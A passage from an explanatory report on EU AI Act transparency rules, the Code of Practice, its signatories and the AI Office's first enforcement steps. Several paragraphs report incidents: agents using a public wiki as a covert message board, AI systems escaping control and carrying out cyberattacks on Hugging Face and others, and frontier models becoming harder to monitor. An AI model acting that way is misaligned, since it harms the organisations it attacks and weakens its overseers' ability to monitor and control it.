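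The EU threshold is a tenth of California's. The invented model used earlier to illustrate SB 53 took 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train on 30 trillion tokens of text, just short of the EU threshold. Training it on 35 trillion tokens would take 1.05 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU threshold but far below California's.

The act describes these duties in general terms, and a separate Code of Practice fills in the details. Independent experts drafted the Code, which was published on July 10, 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signing is voluntary, and companies that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the act. Companies that don't sign have to show compliance another way. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk.

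### Who can read each document

The table sorts the main documents by reader. It relies mostly on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

| Document | Models | AI Office | Companies building on the model | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Documentation Form | All, except some open models | On request | Relevant parts on request, normally within 14 days | Recommended |
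| Copyright policy | All | Can ask for it | No special right | Summary encouraged |
| Training-data summary | All | Yes | Yes | Required |
| Safety framework | Systemic risk | Full text within five business days of completion | No special right | Summary in some cases |
| Safety and Security Model Report | Systemic risk | Before release | No special right | Summary in some cases |
| Serious incident report | Systemic risk | Yes, within two days for the most urgent cases | No special right | Not required |

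The Model Documentation Form is the closest thing in the Code to a model card for every model. It covers the licence, version, release date, technical design, intended uses, training method, data and energy use. The Code only recommends publishing the form, so a developer can fill it in and keep it for the required ten years without making it public.

Readers would learn little about severe risks if the form were published, because it has no heading for dangerous-capability evaluations. Those results belong in the Safety and Security Model Report, which goes to the regulator, the AI Office. Much like a good system card, that report covers how the developer identified and analysed the risks, what it did about them, how the model behaves and what outside evaluators contributed.

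Incident reports are confidential too. In September 2026, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed one about its agents, which had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. But a spokesman wouldn't say when the report had arrived, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, an article from a German AI news site (Cornelißen, 2026). Developers have to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and outsiders can't check whether OpenAI did so unless they know that date.

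### When the Code calls for a public summary

Under the safety chapter, signatories should publish high-level summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports when this is needed to reduce risks. They don't have to if the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer", meaning it is no riskier than one that has already been fully assessed.

Both conditions leave a lot to the developer's judgment. A company could argue that officials already have the full report and that a public summary wouldn't make anyone safer. It could also use the exception for a cheaper or slightly updated model. Google made much the same argument about Gemini 3.5 Flash when it referred readers to the Gemini 3.1 Pro card for severe risks.

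Under these rules, a developer can give regulators safety documentation that the public never sees. xAI, which has signed the safety chapter, appears not to have published a card for Grok 4.7. If the model has systemic risk and xAI offers it in the EU, the AI Office should have received a model report before the launch on September 21, 2026. Outsiders can't tell from the lack of a public card whether the office received one.

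SB 53 requires large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments with every new frontier model. The EU asks for more detail but lets companies keep it private.

The Code could still lead to more public evidence through outside testers. After release, signatories must give enough independent evaluators free access to their most advanced models, including versions with minimal safeguards, again with an exception for similarly safe models. They must publish the standards they use to choose evaluators and can't retaliate against evaluators who test and publish in good faith. They can normally ask an evaluator to hold back findings for no more than 30 business days. These tests would come too late for launch day, but they could supply results the developer left out.

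### What the exemption for open models covers

Developers of free and open-source models don't have to fill in the Model Documentation Form or give the corresponding information to the AI Office or companies that build on the model. They still need a copyright policy and a training-data summary.

The open-source exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. A small open-weight model under the Apache 2.0 licence would normally be exempt from the documentation duties, but a frontier model under the same licence would need the full set of documents, including the safety report.

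Not every open-weight model counts as open-source. Licences that restrict who may use a model, or for what, probably don't qualify, which would exclude Meta's licence for Llama 4. As a result, a developer that adds a usage policy to its licence may have more paperwork than one that allows any use.

The exemption helps explain why so many of the most popular models on Hugging Face have sparse model cards, since most have permissive licences and many are small. It is a weak justification for sparse documentation from a developer near the frontier.

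### Who signed the Code

The Commission lists 21 companies and organisations that signed the whole Code. The 12 large developers whose newest models were checked earlier are divided as follows:

| Position | Developers |
|---|---|
| Signed all three chapters | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI |
| Signed the safety chapter only | xAI |
| Publicly refused | Meta |
| Not on the list | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai |

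Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went well beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter that matters most for severe risks, so it has to show in another way that it meets its transparency and copyright duties.

No Chinese developer is on the list of signatories. The Commission warns that some signatories may not appear immediately, but the Code is more than a year old, so a delay probably doesn't explain why all four are missing.

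The act still applies to companies that stay off the list. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, points out that the rules cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters. DeepSeek or Meta could comply fully by sending the AI Office documents of its own design, or it could do nothing, and the public would see little difference.

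### Deadlines, fines and staff

The duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025. Developers of models released before that date have until August 2, 2027, to comply. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4 were all released before August 2025, so their missing or late cards in 2025 didn't break these rules.

For the first year, the Commission couldn't enforce the duties. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, test models, and order a company to reduce risks or withdraw a model from the European market. Before giving such an order, it normally holds talks with the company, which can offer commitments that the Commission can then make binding.

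The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for any company with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could owe up to €300 million, compared with California's limit of $1 million per violation. Cornelißen notes that the Commission can also fine companies for giving wrong, incomplete or misleading answers to its requests, and for refusing access to a model.

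*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people just before enforcement began. The whole office is larger and can get help from other bodies. By September 10, the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But 36 people can't closely check every claim in reports that may each run to hundreds of pages.

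People outside the office can help it find missing documents. It now has a complaint form for the public, a confidential channel for whistleblowers and a channel for companies that build on other developers' models, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article by Gao (高, 2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. A software company that never received the information it asked for could complain through the last of these.

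Several campaign groups, some researchers and two members of the European Parliament have written an open letter to EU leaders about a more basic weakness. They complain that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. They want the EU to build the capacity to check such claims, including those about computing power and test results. They seem right, particularly because so few of the documents are public. Critics can find mistakes in a system card that Anthropic publishes, but only the AI Office can find them in a report that a company sends to it alone.

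### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the document, titled "Simple request for information", from the perspective of a lawyer who represents model developers. Developers of models with systemic risk also got questions about their extra duties.

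Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described the questions two days later in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. On safety, the Commission asked about:

- cybersecurity and the physical protection of models, so that neither people nor an AI could steal them
- how much access outside evaluators get
- what companies do with safety recommendations from outsiders
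- how companies monitor the use of a model after release

The Commission separately asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. The number of companies it questioned about safety is unknown.

Virkkunen didn't name any recipients, but said they included some developers of the most advanced models and that the Commission had left out others because it was already in close contact with them. In September, Cornelißen cited a similar report that the requests had gone mainly to companies without such contacts. The Commission was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic, so neither was an obvious recipient of the August letters.

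On October 9, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from these two companies after AI systems had got out of control and carried out several cyberattacks. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also reported that the EU was investigating them. According to a summary of the Euronews report in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

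The Commission later asked both companies for more details. Uuk's newsletter reports that, according to a Commission spokesperson, the new questions covered the number of incidents, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices since. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

OpenAI and Anthropic therefore clearly received requests by the autumn, but it isn't well established that they were among the first recipients on August 24. No other recipient has been reliably identified, so it isn't known whether any Chinese company got one.

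As of December 6, the Commission was assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open as early as December. No fine or order to withdraw a model has been reported.

Even a formal investigation might not lead to more public documents, because it would concern AI agents that attacked other organisations, including Hugging Face, rather than a missing system card. Constantin notes that lawyers told reporters the act's research exemption may cover the testing of unreleased models. If they are right, some of the most serious incidents of 2026 happened during testing that the act doesn't regulate.

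### Evidence of a change in public documents

The clearest evidence concerns training data, because every developer has to publish a summary of it. Euractiv reports that many companies had provided only sketchy information by August 2026, and some had provided none. The Commission contacted developers that hadn't published the required form.

A year of legal duties without enforcement therefore wasn't enough to get every developer to publish a summary. Some of the gaps may be legal, since developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older models. But the Commission evidently saw grounds to question some companies. If those companies publish summaries in the months after the August letters, that would be good evidence that enforcement affects whether summaries are published, but it wouldn't show the same for safety results.

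There is little evidence so far that the act has led more companies to publish safety frameworks. The Code has required signatories with systemic-risk models to write one since August 2025, but METR's count of companies with published frameworks didn't rise between March and December that year. Companies may have written new frameworks and sent them only to the AI Office, which the Code often allows.

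Mistral is a European company and signed the whole Code. In June 2026, ten months after the duties began, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers still found little or nothing to assess in Mistral's public information on dangerous capabilities. If any of Mistral's models had systemic risk, the AI Office should have had a safety report on them, but Mistral evidently didn't publish much of it.

The Transparency Index can't show an effect of the Code, because it covered models from May 2025, two months before the Code came out.

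The act may have prompted two documents from other signatories, but each has another possible explanation. xAI's Grok 4 card is dated 18 days after the duties began, but the model was released in July 2025, before that date, so the company had two more years to comply. Public criticism explains the card at least as well. The better candidate is Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, whose title closely resembles the Code's name for the report that goes to the AI Office. Google may have adapted one document for both the office and the public. But it had already published a long report on Gemini 3 Pro under the name of its own framework, so the new title could reflect a change of format more than a decision to disclose additional information.

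The timing of DeepSeek's recent disclosures, a few months after enforcement of the act began, does not show that the act caused them. Chinese guidance and the release practices of DeepSeek's competitors were changing in the same period. The title of Concordia AI's assessment includes "systemic risk", a term the act also uses, so European rules may have influenced how Concordia framed its work. The shared term is only weak evidence of that influence, and it reveals little about why DeepSeek commissioned the assessment.

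DeepSeek's promise to publish a card with safety results for every general-purpose model also goes further than the Code, under which it could have sent its results to the AI Office and published a summary only in some cases. DeepSeek may still have acted partly because it wanted to sell to European customers, but establishing that would require a statement from DeepSeek about its reasons or a policy document that refers to the European rules.
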